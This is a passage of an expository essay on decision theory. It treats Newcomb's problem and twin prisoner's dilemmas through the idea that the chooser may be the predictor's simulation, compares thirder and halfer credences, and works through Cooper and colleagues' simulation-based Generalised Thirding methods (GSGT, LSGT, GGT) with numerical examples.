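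### Prediction as copying

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Aaronson wanted a reason for taking one box that did not require the future to affect the past. He defined "you" as anything sufficient to predict your future behaviour. On this definition, anyone who can predict a person that well is running another copy of them, much as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

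Aaronson supported the definition by describing a choice that is hard to foresee. A chooser who resents the predictor might remember a summer camp, a patronising counsellor and some hidden candy bars, then count the letters in the names and take one box because the total, 27, is odd. Since people could base the choice on any memory or feeling, anyone who can reliably predict it should be able to predict everything else about them. Aaronson called such a prediction task "you-complete". The predictor must then be running a simulation detailed enough to be a copy of the chooser. The chooser cannot tell which of the two they are, even by pinching themselves, because the copy does the same.

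Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, reached the same conclusion by asking how the predictor could be so accurate. Some actions are easy to predict, but others may depend on almost any detail of a person's memories and inclinations. Neal thought the only plausible way to predict those was to measure the brain very precisely and simulate it. If consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, as functionalists hold, then the simulation is a conscious being, and the chooser cannot rule out being that simulation. Neal, a statistician, had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it.

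Neal added that this weakens the argument that appeals to a friend who can see into the boxes. If the chooser is a simulation, the friend may not be there, and a friend who is there and understands the situation will recommend taking one box.

None of this involves backward causation. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online post by a mathematics student who had arrived at the idea independently, sets out the order of events. The predictor scans agent A and creates a simulation, agent B. B faces imitation boxes and decides, and the predictor uses B's decision to fill the real boxes. A then decides. Only B's decision affects the prediction, but neither agent knows which one it is. In the comments, Neal compared this to people who know from family lore that they descend from someone famous, but don't know whether they are the grandchild or the great-grandchild. Causal decision theory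 can handle this ordinary kind of uncertainty.

### How much credence one-boxing needs

Cooper and colleagues work out what a causalist should do with equal credence in being real and being simulated. If the chooser is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real box. If the chooser is real, taking one box loses $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

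A much lower credence is enough to favor one-boxing. If c is the credence in being simulated, the advantage of one-boxing is 1,000,000c − 1,000(1 − c), which is positive whenever c is above 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. Suppose a chooser thinks there is only a 1% chance that the predictor uses a simulation. The chooser's credence in being simulated is then about 1% under thirding and 0.5% under halfing, and both are above the threshold.

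The required credence is this low, like Lewis's threshold of 0.5005, because the prize is a thousand times the sum in the clear box. If the prize were $2,500 and the clear box still held $1,000, the chooser would need a credence above 2/7, or about 29%.

Flipping a coin does not help the chooser. Aaronson supposes that if someone takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with the same probability. The expected payoff is then 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1.

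### A predictor who is right 75% of the time

Cooper and colleagues show how to represent a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. The predictor flips a coin. On heads, the predictor guesses, filling the box with probability ½. On tails, the predictor simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. A one-boxer then finds the box full with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, and a two-boxer with probability 0.25.

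This case has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem. If the coin lands heads, only the real chooser decides, and if it lands tails, the simulation decides first and then the real chooser does. A thirder's credence in being the simulation is 1/3, and a halfer's is 1/4. With $1 million at stake, a causalist with either credence takes one box.

The choice of rule matters when the prize is only $2,500. Judged beforehand, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × 2,500 = $1,875 and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × 2,500 + 1,000 = $1,625, so one-boxing is better by $250. A causalist's estimate depends on the credences:

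| Position | Causal gain from one-boxing | Thirder's credence | Halfer's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, real chooser | −$1,000 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, real chooser | −$1,000 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails, simulated chooser | +$2,500 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Average gain | | +$167 | −$125 |

The thirder takes one box, as the ex ante optimal policy requires, and the halfer takes both.

The halfer undervalues one-boxing after tails. Switching from a policy of two-boxing to one of one-boxing changes both decisions in a tails run, which gains 2,500 − 1,000 = $1,500. In a heads run the switch loses $1,000. Since the coin is fair, the switch is worth $250 on average. A causalist considers one decision at a time, so after tails, one-boxing now either gains $2,500 or loses $1,000, depending on which of the two decisions it is. The halfer divides the probability of tails between these two positions and so counts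 the average of the two amounts, $750, instead of their sum. The thirder gives each of the two positions as much weight as the single position after heads, so the two amounts are added. The thirder's $167 is the planner's $250 divided by 1.5, the expected number of decisions in a run.

As in the driver's problem, halfing works for an evidentialist, who counts the full $1,500, but it gives a causalist the wrong answer for any prize between $2,000 and $3,000.

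A causalist halfer's choice also depends on how the mistakes arise. Neal imagines a predictor who always runs an accurate simulation but has a careless assistant who introduces errors afterwards. Suppose the assistant reverses the result a quarter of the time. The predictor is again right 75% of the time, but every run now contains one simulated decision and one real one, so thirders and halfers both have credence 1/2 in being simulated. In the simulation, taking one box raises the chance of the $2,500 from 1/4 to 3/4, which is worth $1,250. In reality, it loses $1,000. The average gain is ½ × 1,250 − ½ × 1,000 = $125, so both take one box. The thirder takes one box in both versions, but the halfer's choice changes even though each policy has the same prospects as before.

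### Updateless policies and visible money

In 2016 Jessica Taylor applied the same reasoning to a wider class of problems, in which an agent repeatedly receives an observation and acts, with no memory of earlier rounds. A predictor's simulation of the agent is another round. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the ex ante optimal policy whatever it later observes. Taylor used the same small shift of probability as Piccione and Rubinstein to prove that every policy UDT recommends is also ratifiable for a causalist with thirding beliefs.

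The class includes problems in which the agent seems to know too much to have any reason to one-box. *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a later post that builds on Taylor's result, describes two transparent boxes, a small one containing $100 and a large one containing either $1,000 or nothing. The predictor first simulates the agent facing two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the real agent also faces two full boxes. Otherwise, the real agent finds the large box empty.

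An agent that might be in the simulation cannot conclude that the real box is full because it sees a full one. Suppose it expects to take only the large box whenever both are full. It then faces full boxes once in the simulation and once in reality, and gives credence 1/2 to being in each. Taking one box in the simulation means that the real agent later collects $1,000 instead of the $100 in the small box, a gain of $900. Taking one box in reality loses $100. The average gain is $400, so a causalist has no reason to depart from the policy.

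*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* applies the argument to counterfactual mugging. In this problem, a predictor flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. If the predictor runs a simulation whenever the coin lands heads, an agent who is asked for the money is equally likely to be the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads. Paying then gains ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100 = $499,950 on average, even though the agent seems to have already lost the toss and to have nothing to gain.

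Taylor's result does not hold in reverse, because some ratifiable policies are not optimal. *CDT=EDT=UDT* originally presented the theories as equivalent, but its author later corrected the equation in the title and no longer endorses the research direction it proposed.

### Predicting without simulating

Readers of Aaronson's post immediately objected that a predictor needs to know only which box someone will take, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that he was defining a complete emulation as anything that can predict the person's behaviour. This makes the claim true by definition and gives the chooser no reason to think that the predictor contains anyone. The letter-counting argument is stronger, but another reader pointed out that people have limited powers of reasoning and cannot base a choice on just anything. Aaronson then claimed only that the predictor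 must reproduce whatever the choice might be sensitive to, at least at the moment of choosing.

A reader called Wolfgang also noticed that the argument could undermine itself. If it became famous, the predictor would need only to check whether each person knew and accepted it, without simulating anyone. Those who accepted the argument would then find the million in place and do better by taking both boxes.

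Neal answered in 2006 that anyone who took the problem seriously should at least hint at how such accurate predictions were possible without simulation. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes how a predictor could be moderately accurate by sorting people into categories and recording how each category has chosen. In one example, Norwegians and Italians settled a town, and their descendants differ in religion, reading and diet. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because of church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The example involves no simulation, and Neal argues that the residents should take both boxes.

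Neal supports this with an impersonal version of the problem, in which the predictor makes a single prediction for a whole population. If most people would take one box, everyone's opaque box contains the million, and otherwise nobody's does. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20% and start by considering the two equally likely. A participant who sees themselves as typical treats their own choice as evidence about the majority. If they take one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

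(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

An evidentialist therefore takes one box. But if anyone finds a million, everyone does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population. One-boxers can't point to their own wealth here as evidence that they chose well. An evidentialist could answer that populations of one-boxers are richer than populations of two-boxers, but no single participant can move from one population to the other.

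Neal still holds that only simulation could make a predictor nearly perfect, and that one-boxing is correct if the predictor simulates. On this view, causal decision theory gives the right answer in every version of the problem, but the answer depends on the predictor's method. If the predictor compensates for unreliable simulations by running several, Neal finds that the chooser may do best by randomising. For example, if the predictor runs three and follows the majority, a chooser who nearly always takes one box can occasionally take both at almost no risk, because one simulation that takes both boxes does not change the prediction.

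The objection therefore limits the argument without refuting it. A chooser who knows nothing about the predictor's method, and faces the usual amounts of money, should still take one box if they have even a slight suspicion of being simulated. A chooser who knows that the predictor consulted a library list has no such suspicion, so causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, although the ex ante optimal policy is still to take one. Neal accepts this disagreement. Neal also thinks that the prisoner's dilemma resembles the impersonal problem more than the standard one, and so recommends defecting. Cooper and colleagues want causal decision theory to agree with ex ante optimality in such cases as well, so they need a reason for the agent to identify with something that is not literally a simulation.

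### Whether a duplicate is the agent

Their suggested reason is that identity might depend only on function or behaviour. If an agent believes that something will act exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as an exact copy, even if it is only a prediction in the predictor's mind. This goes further than the functionalism Neal relies on. Neal's simulated chooser reproduces a whole course of thought, including the experience of seeing the boxes, whereas a prediction need match only the final act. A note on which an infallible predictor has written "one box" also matches that act, but it is hard to believe that the agent might be the note.

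Someone who rejects functionalism can object even to the detailed simulation, arguing that a computer program has no experiences, so anyone having experiences must be the real chooser. With $1 million at stake, a small doubt about this view is enough to support one-boxing, but at $2,500 the objector would need a credence of more than 2/7 in being simulated.

Intuition is a poor guide to which side is right. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, observes that our sense of personal identity evolved because it helps us plan ahead. We did not evolve with duplication or induced amnesia, so we have no reason to expect good intuitions about which copy we will turn out to be.

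One could also treat the credences as part of a method of calculation, as Cooper and colleagues treat the coin-flipping predictor. They use it because it matches the 75% accuracy, and they do not suggest that a real predictor with that record must flip a coin. On this reading, nobody has to believe that a note might be conscious. But the chooser then loses the original reason for one-boxing, that they might really be inside the predictor, and the model needs another justification.

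### Whose money a simulation wants

The calculations above all assume that a simulated chooser wants the real chooser to be rich. Aaronson told a reader who asked about this that the goal, by assumption, is to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the theory may fail here. A simulated chooser who wants money for itself has no reason to help the real one. If simulated money is worth having, it should take both simulated boxes, and if simulated money is worthless, its choice does not matter to it. The real chooser loses $1,000 by taking one box, so a selfish causalist who is unsure which one they are takes both.

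The game from the first section, in which a twin can give up 1 point to give the other 2, shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the agent has credence 1/2 in being either twin and considers only the causal effects of cooperating now.

| What the agent cares about | Gain if it is twin A | Gain if it is twin B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin A's points | −1 | +2 | +1/2 |
| The points of whichever twin it is | −1 | −1 | −1 |
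| Both twins' points together | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The first row is the earlier result for an agent that cares only about the original's points. The other rows use the same credences. An agent that cares about whichever twin it is would lose a point by cooperating in either position, so it defects regardless of its uncertainty. An agent that cares equally about both twins would cooperate even if it knew which one it was.

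Neal replies that the simulated chooser may sympathise with the real one, or may have planned all along to give the money to charity. The charity case works well because a chooser who wants a particular cause to have the money wants this whether real or simulated. Sympathy is less certain, although $1,000 is a small sacrifice for a fair chance of giving someone a million. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson restated the argument and assumed that the person and the simulation have common interests. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* adds that someone designing an agent would want its simulated versions to serve the real one. This is a reason to build agents that way, but it does not show that an agent with other goals is irrational.

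These replies suit Newcomb's problem, where only one party has money at stake. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, both parties are real and may each want the money. *Can you control the past* describes such a case, with a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and doesn't care about its copies. This agent has no causal reason to cooperate, even if it can't tell which copy it is.

Cooper and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving the agent a single utility function over final outcomes, which applies whichever instance it might be. Their bank robber, Dorothea, wants a short sentence for the real Dorothea, and so does every simulation of her. She supposes that she might be a simulation of Dorothea that her twin, Theodora, runs while deciding what to do. She does not have to suppose that she might be Theodora, who wants a short sentence for Theodora. A simulation has no prison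 sentence of its own, so it is more natural for it to care about the real Dorothea's sentence than it would be for Theodora. But this is still an assumption about the simulation's preferences, and it does not follow from any rule for assigning credences.

### Theories in which one choice settles both

Other theories recommend cooperation and one-boxing without relying on the agent's uncertainty about whether it is a simulation. Timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010, and the later functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat a choice as determining the output of the agent's decision procedure. Both the agent's act and an accurate prediction of it depend on this output, which is a logical fact. Cooper and colleagues note that these theories resemble the simulation argument in treating the prediction as dependent on the agent's choice. In the simulation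 argument, however, the agent can influence either the prediction or the real act, but never both.

Functional decision theory and simulation-based beliefs both favor taking one box, but by different amounts. In functional decision theory, taking one box brings the million and gives up the thousand, a gain of $999,000. For a causalist with equal credences in being real and simulated, taking one box brings the million only if the agent is simulated and gives up the thousand only if the agent is real. The average gain is $499,500, exactly half as much. In the small game, the two approaches lead selfish twins to choose differently. Under functional decision theory, an agent's choice settles what both twins do, so each twin gets 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, and even a selfish twin cooperates. With simulation-based beliefs, the same selfish twin defects.

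A theory of this kind doesn't require the simulation to be conscious or to care about anyone else, but it does require an account of what would be different if a fixed procedure produced an output other than its actual one. Philosophers call such suppositions logical counterfactuals, and *CDT=EDT=UDT* treats finding a satisfactory account of them as an open problem. Causalists who rely on self-locating beliefs need only consider the ordinary effects of an act in each place where it might occur.

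Armstrong's anthropic decision theory also does without credences about location. It uses the agent's preferences, the ordinary probabilities of events such as coin tosses, and what Armstrong calls self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are related that become true if the agents hold them. If both twins in the small game believe they will act alike and choose on that basis, they do act alike, and cooperation is better for each of them. Armstrong presents the theory as a practical way to secure such gains and does not claim that it is the ideal decision theory.

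Armstrong emphasizes how copies value one another. Identical agents can have different preferences if they express them with pronouns, like two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin and creates one person after heads, or two identical people in separate rooms after tails. Each can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If they care about everyone's total winnings, buying at price x is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive for any price below about 67 cents. If they care about average winnings, it is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, and they should pay no more than 50 cents. A thirder's credence in tails is 2/3 and a halfer's is 1/2, so an observer might take the two groups for thirders and halfers, although they differ only in whether they value total or average winnings.

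## When no finite number of simulations reproduces the counterpart

Cooper and colleagues turn the argument that the chooser might be a simulation into a general method. They model a dependant as running a fixed number of simulations of the agent, each of which draws one act from the agent's policy, and then responding to those acts. If such a model reproduces the dependant's behaviour exactly for every policy the agent might have, the agent can apply Generalised Thirding to it, dividing its credence between being itself and being each of the simulations. This is global-simulation based Generalised Thirding (GSGT). The agent and its simulations share one policy, draw separately and want the same thing, as the absentminded driver's two selves do. Piccione and Rubinstein's proof therefore applies, and every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable.

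For some counterparts, no fixed number of simulations is enough. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the bank robber Dorothea chooses once, while her twin Theodora chooses on two separate wakings. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both, and Dorothea loses 2 units of utility by cooperating and gains 3 if Theodora cooperates.

While Dorothea decides, she is under a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaves her reasoning alone. If her policy is to cooperate with probability p, the drugged Dorothea cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She believes that Theodora cooperates on both wakings with this same overall probability. Theodora's two choices are independent, so on each waking she cooperates with probability

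√(0.8p + 0.1).

This is about 0.32 if Dorothea's policy is always to defect and 0.95 if it is always to cooperate.

Mutual defection is worth 2 to Dorothea, so the ex ante value of her policy is

2 + 3(0.8p + 0.1) − 2(0.8p + 0.1) = 2.1 + 0.8p.

The only ex ante optimal policy is to cooperate with certainty, which is worth 2.9. Always defecting is worth 2.1.

If Theodora responded to a fixed number of sampled acts, her probability of cooperating would be a polynomial in p. Enough samples can reproduce any polynomial whose values stay strictly between 0 and 1, but no number of them can reproduce a square root, so GSGT does not apply here. Yet this Theodora is not strange, since her response rises smoothly as Dorothea becomes more cooperative. Cooper and colleagues offer three ways to give Dorothea suitable beliefs about Theodora.

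### Approximating with more samples

One way is to replace Theodora with a close approximation that does work by sampling. On each waking, the approximate Theodora draws N acts from Dorothea's policy and uses the share that are cooperative in place of p in the square-root formula. If three of four sampled acts are cooperative, she cooperates with probability √0.7, or about 0.84. When Dorothea's policy is p = 1/2, the real Theodora cooperates with probability 0.707, and the approximate one with probability 0.632 if N = 1, 0.690 if N = 4 and 0.7065 if N = 100.

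Cooper and colleagues prove that this method works for any continuous dependence function. The convergence is uniform, so the largest error over all policies shrinks to zero as N grows. This happens because the share in a large sample is usually close to p, and a continuous function gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Continuity is also necessary, because polynomials cannot converge uniformly to a function that jumps.

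They also show that as N grows, the optimal policies of the approximate problems come arbitrarily close to the set of optimal policies of the original problem. If the approximate dependants behave almost like the original ones under every policy, each policy has almost the same ex ante value in both problems. A policy that is optimal in the approximate problem is therefore close to optimal in the original. Each optimal policy of an approximate problem is also ratifiable in that problem under GSGT, so there is always a sequence of ratifiable policies that converges to the set of optimal policies of the original.

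In Dorothea's case, the approximation contains 2N simulations of her, N on each waking, and one drugged Dorothea. Her credence in being one of the simulations is 2N/(2N + 1). If she is, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that waking by about 0.4/(N√(0.8p + 0.1)). This matters only if Theodora also cooperates on the other waking, which has probability close to √(0.8p + 0.1). The square roots cancel, so the chance of full cooperation rises by about 0.4/N, which is worth 1.2/N to Dorothea. If she is the drugged Dorothea, cooperating costs 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, because her decision takes effect only 80% of the time. The average advantage of cooperating is therefore about

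(2N × 1.2/N − 1.6)/(2N + 1) = 0.8/(2N + 1).

The error in this estimate shrinks faster than 1/N, so for large enough N the only ratifiable policy is to cooperate with certainty.

Dorothea can go wrong when N is small. Suppose N = 1 and she expects to defect. If she is a simulation, cooperating would raise Theodora's chance of cooperating on that waking from 0.316 to 0.949, but Theodora would probably defect on the other waking, so the gain is only 0.6. Dorothea's credence in being a simulation is 2/3, so her expected gain from cooperating is 0.4, which is less than her expected loss of 0.53, and she continues to defect. Always defecting is also ratifiable with two samples per waking, but not with three or more.

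### Wiggles

An approximation can be close to the real dependence everywhere and still have the wrong slope, and the slope determines which policies are ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which the agent gets 1 if a single dependant takes a certain act and 0 otherwise, so the ex ante value of a policy is the dependant's probability of taking that act.

Suppose this probability is 0.1 + 0.8p. The value rises steadily with p, and only p = 1 is ratifiable. Adding a small ripple, 0.01 sin(300p), changes the function by at most 0.01, but its slope now varies between −2.2 and 3.8, so it has nearly fifty peaks between p = 0 and p = 1. At each peak and trough, a small change in policy makes no difference to first order, so all these policies are ratifiable in the approximate problem, although none is ratifiable in the real one.

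Cooper and colleagues make the ripples lower and closer together as the approximation improves, while keeping them steep enough to reverse the original slope. A polynomial can approximate both the ripples and their slopes, so GSGT applies at every stage. The approximations converge uniformly to the real dependence, yet every policy from 0 to 1 is the limit of some sequence of ratifiable policies. Being such a limit for *some* sequence of approximations is therefore no reason to prefer a policy. Optimal policies meet a stricter condition, because every sequence of approximations has ratifiable policies that approach the optimal set. Cooper and colleagues expect far fewer policies to meet this condition but do not work out which ones do.

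Sampling shares, as in Dorothea's case, does not create such ripples. If the real response rises with p, replacing a defecting sample with a cooperating one always raises the approximate response too. But the convergence theorems do not require the agent to choose this approximation over a rippled one.

The method also leaves Dorothea without definite beliefs about the real problem. As N grows, her credence in being the drugged Dorothea falls towards zero, and so does the effect of each simulated act. Her policies converge, but she has no credences in the limit, because nobody can spread credence equally over infinitely many simulations. At every finite N, she has coherent beliefs, but they are about a Theodora who differs slightly from her sister.

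### LSGT: matching small changes

Since ratifiability depends only on small changes, the simulations need not reproduce Theodora's behaviour for every policy. They need to get it right for the policy Dorothea expects to follow and for policies very close to it. This is the idea behind local-simulation-based Generalised Thirding (LSGT). For each policy π, the agent chooses a number of samples N and a response rule g such that, for a small shift of size ε towards any other policy π′,

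F(π + ε(π′ − π)) = E[g(A₁, …, A_N)] + o(ε).

Here F is the dependence function, and A₁ to A_N are acts drawn from the shifted policy. The term o(ε) is an error that shrinks faster than ε. GSGT requires a single N and g that work for every policy, whereas under LSGT they may differ between policies.

If Dorothea expects to cooperate with certainty, one simulation per waking is enough. Theodora cooperates with probability √0.9, or about 0.949, if the simulation cooperates, and with probability 0.527 if it defects. Her response to a general p is now a straight line tangent to the real curve at p = 1.

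Dorothea has credence 1/3 in being her drugged self and 2/3 in being one of the two simulations. As a simulation, she raises Theodora's chance of cooperating on that waking by 0.422. Theodora cooperates on the other with probability 0.949, so the chance of full cooperation rises by 0.4, which is worth 1.2. The advantage of cooperating is

(2/3) × 1.2 − (1/3) × 1.6 = 4/15.

She therefore has no reason to depart from the policy.

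The straight line fits other policies poorly. If Dorothea always defects, it puts Theodora's chance of cooperating at 0.527 per waking, when the real figure is 0.316. If Dorothea expected to defect but kept this model, she would find defecting better by about 0.09 and would keep defecting. LSGT requires her to use a model fitted to defection instead. The real curve is steeper there, and no response to a single simulation can match it, because Theodora would need a probability of cooperating above 1. Two simulations per waking are enough to match it. Theodora then cooperates with probability 0.316 if neither simulation cooperates and 0.949 if one does. Dorothea now has credence 4/5 in being a simulation, and cooperating is better by 0.16, so always defecting is not ratifiable.

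Cooper and colleagues prove that the ratifiable policies under LSGT are exactly those from which no small shift raises ex ante value to first order. These always include the optimal policies. The result follows from comparing the real problem with one in which the dependants follow the local model for every policy. GSGT applies to that second problem, which has the same slopes as the real one at the chosen policy, so a causalist reaches the same verdict on the policy in both.

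A local model exists exactly when the dependence function is differentiable (roughly, when its graph has no corners or jumps). Enough simulations can match any finite slope, because a majority vote among many samples can turn a small change in policy into a much larger change in the result. Near p = 1/2, this amplification grows roughly with the square root of the number of samples.

No such model works at a corner, and the best policy may be at one. In the small game where a player can give up 1 point so that the other gets 2, suppose the counterpart matches the agent's probability of cooperating, p, up to 1/2 but never goes higher. The agent's payoff then rises until p = 1/2 and falls afterwards. The optimal policy is therefore p = 1/2, a corner where the counterpart responds to a decrease in p but not to an increase. LSGT gives no beliefs there. The sampling approximation still works,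 and with any even number of samples its optimal policy is exactly 1/2. It therefore covers some problems that LSGT cannot, but its counterpart is slightly inaccurate.

### GGT: weighting by sensitivity

Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT) keeps the attention to small changes but drops the simulations. Each dependant receives a weight ρ and a transformation function τ, which gives the dependant's policy when the agent, supposing itself to be in the dependant's position, takes an act a. They must satisfy

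F(π + ε(a − π)) = F(π) + ερ(τ(a) − F(π)) + o(ε).

As the agent's policy moves towards a, the dependant's policy moves towards τ(a) at ρ times the rate. Because the transformation function τ sets the direction, a counterpart who always does the opposite of the agent can have a weight ρ of 1 and a τ that swaps the two acts. An exact copy can also have a weight of 1, with a τ that leaves every act unchanged, which gives ordinary GT. A dependant whose policy does not respond to the agent's can have a weight of 0.

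The agent's credence in being at position s, which belongs to dependant i, is

P(s | π) = ρᵢ E[#(s) | π] / Σ ρⱼ E[#(s′) | π],

where the sum runs over all positions s′, each multiplied by the weight of its own dependant j. As under GT, credence is proportional to the expected number of visits, except that each visit now counts ρ times. The resulting ratifiable policies are the same as under LSGT, and also the same as under GSGT wherever GSGT applies.

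For Dorothea's problem, Cooper and colleagues give Theodora a weight of 2 and the drugged Dorothea a weight of 0.8. Theodora has two wakings, so Dorothea's credence in being at one of them is 4/4.8 = 5/6. When she expects to cooperate with certainty, cooperating at Theodora's position means that Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949, and defecting means 0.738. The difference is half as large as it was under LSGT, because the weight is twice as large. After allowing for the other waking, cooperating raises the chance of full cooperation by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. At her own position, Dorothea's act now takes effect unchanged and costs the full 2, since the weight of 0.8 already allows for the drug. The advantage of cooperating is

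(5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6.

The weight of 0.8 is slightly too small for the formal definition, which requires at least 8/9. When Dorothea expects to cooperate with certainty, her drugged self cooperates with probability 0.9, and with a weight of 0.8, τ would have to map defection to a cooperation probability of −0.1. A weight of 1 is valid, with τ mapping cooperation to a cooperation probability of 0.9 and defection to 0.1. The advantage of cooperating is then 0.16 instead of 1/6, and the recommendation is the same. The published 0.8 still makes sense as an expected number of instances, since Dorothea's own reasoning determines her act with that probability.

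### Why the three results agree

The advantages all come from the same quantity. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for any valid weights, the rate at which ex ante value changes as the policy moves towards an act equals the total weight of all expected instances multiplied by the causal gain from that act. For Dorothea, ex ante value rises by 0.8 as p goes from 0 to 1, so

advantage of cooperating = 0.8 / total weight.

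| Beliefs when Dorothea expects to cooperate | Weight of each waking | Weight of drugged Dorothea | Total weight | Credence in being drugged Dorothea | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-sample approximation | N | 1 | 2N + 1 | 1/(2N + 1) | about 0.8/(2N + 1) |
| LSGT | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 0.8/3 = 4/15 |
| GGT | 2 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1/6 | 0.8/4.8 = 1/6 |

The absentminded driver's gain from driving on was likewise the ex ante slope divided by the expected number of intersections. The total weight is always positive in these cases, so dividing by it can change the size of the advantage but not its sign. The causalist therefore prefers cooperation whenever a small shift towards it would improve the policy.

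The size of the advantage therefore means little on its own. It is 4/15 under LSGT and 1/6 under GGT because Dorothea divides the same benefit among fewer instances under LSGT, so the larger value alone does not give her a stronger reason to cooperate.

### Weights and numbers of simulations

Giving the dependant a weight of N turns any local model with N simulations into GGT beliefs with the same credences and the same effects for each act. In this sense, GGT includes the simulation methods as special cases.

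But a GGT weight need not be a possible number of simulations. A weight can be a fraction, and even a whole number can be too small. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a dependant who cooperates with probability

F(p) = 16p⁴ / (1 + 16p⁴).

At p = 1/2, this probability is 1/2 and its slope is 2. The smallest weight that works is 2. With that weight, the dependant is certain to choose the same act as the agent, whether that is cooperating or defecting, so each act has the largest possible effect.

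Two simulations cannot each determine what the dependant does, because the dependant would have to both cooperate and defect whenever one simulation cooperated and the other defected. Cooper and colleagues show that varying the number of simulations at random does not help if the average is still 2 or less. With a fixed number, following the majority gives the steepest possible response at p = 1/2. Its slope is 1 with one simulation, 1.5 with three, 1.875 with five and about 2.19 with seven. A slope of 2 therefore requires at least seven simulations, although a GGT weight of 2 is enough.

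The gap arises because simulations share control of a single act, whereas GGT only adds up small effects. It disappears when the agent's policy is deterministic, because a small shift then almost never changes more than one sample at once, and the dependant's rule can respond fully to a single deviating sample without resolving a disagreement among many samples. It also disappears when the weight is 1 or less, because the dependant can run one simulation with probability equal to the weight and otherwise run none.

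The freedom to choose weights leaves Dorothea's credences almost entirely open. If she expects to cooperate, her drugged self can have any weight of at least 8/9, and Theodora any weight of at least 4/9. The smallest pair gives her credence 1/2 in being herself. Other pairs give any credence strictly between 0 and 1, and all of them support cooperation. The problem fixes the product of a position's weight and the effect of acting there. Dorothea can therefore believe that she is very likely to be in Theodora's position but has little influence there, or that she is unlikely to be there but would have a lot of influence if she were.

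### Whether these beliefs are about simulations

Under LSGT, if Dorothea expects to cooperate, she believes that Theodora runs one simulation on each waking, and if she expects to defect, she believes that Theodora runs two. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the simulations depend on the agent's policy "only evidentially but not causally". Learning that she is a defector would change Dorothea's estimate of the number of simulations, but defecting now, in whichever position she occupies, would not cause Theodora to run another one. She therefore keeps the number fixed when comparing the two acts, just as a causalist in Newcomb's problem keeps the contents of the box fixed.

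This is consistent with the causal rule. A CDT agent has to know what would happen if it took each act, given the policy it expects to follow, but need not know what would happen under a completely different policy. Cooper and colleagues compare the result to an equilibrium, in which the beliefs are correct given the policy and the policy is optimal given the beliefs.

The model is harder to believe as a description of Theodora. Her way of simulating Dorothea would have to be fitted in advance to the policy Dorothea turns out to have. Twins might share whatever makes one of them a cooperator, and this could also shape how the other thinks, but nothing in the story explains why the fit should be exact. The model is also false about other policies, as Dorothea could discover by working out what it implies if she always defects. These objections are serious if Dorothea is supposed to think the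 simulations exist, but they matter much less if the simulations are only a way of calculating the slope.

A more natural simulation exists, but it falls outside the definition of GSGT because the number of samples is not fixed. Mathematicians have studied which probabilities can be produced by tossing a coin of unknown bias p as often as necessary. *New coins from old*, by Mossel and Peres, describes a simple machine that turns such tosses into an event with probability √p. It also cites a 1994 result by Keane and O'Brien, who found exactly which functions f(p) can be produced with no limit on the number of tosses or the complexity of the procedure. Apart from constants, these are the continuous functions for which some fixed n satisfies min(f(p), 1 − f(p)) ≥ min(p, 1 − p)ⁿ for every p. Theodora's response meets this condition.

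She could produce it as follows. On each waking she picks a number K at random, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/8, 3 with probability 1/16, 4 with probability 5/128, and so on. She then simulates the drugged Dorothea up to K times. She cooperates as soon as one simulation does, and defects only if all K defect. If x = 0.9 − 0.8p is the drugged Dorothea's probability of defecting, Theodora defects with probability

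x/2 + x²/8 + x³/16 + 5x⁴/128 + … = 1 − √(1 − x).

She therefore cooperates with probability √(1 − x), which is √(0.8p + 0.1), whatever Dorothea's policy is.

The average number of simulations per waking is 1/√(0.8p + 0.1), which is about 1.05 if Dorothea always cooperates and 3.16 if she always defects. GT needs this average to be finite because it divides by the expected number of instances. In *Fast simulation of new coins from old*, Nacu and Peres prove that for a wide class of smooth functions, some procedure exists in which the probability of needing more than n tosses falls exponentially with n. The class includes the square root as long as the coin's bias stays away from 0 and 1. This condition holds here because the drugged Dorothea's probability of cooperating is always between 0.1 and 0.9.

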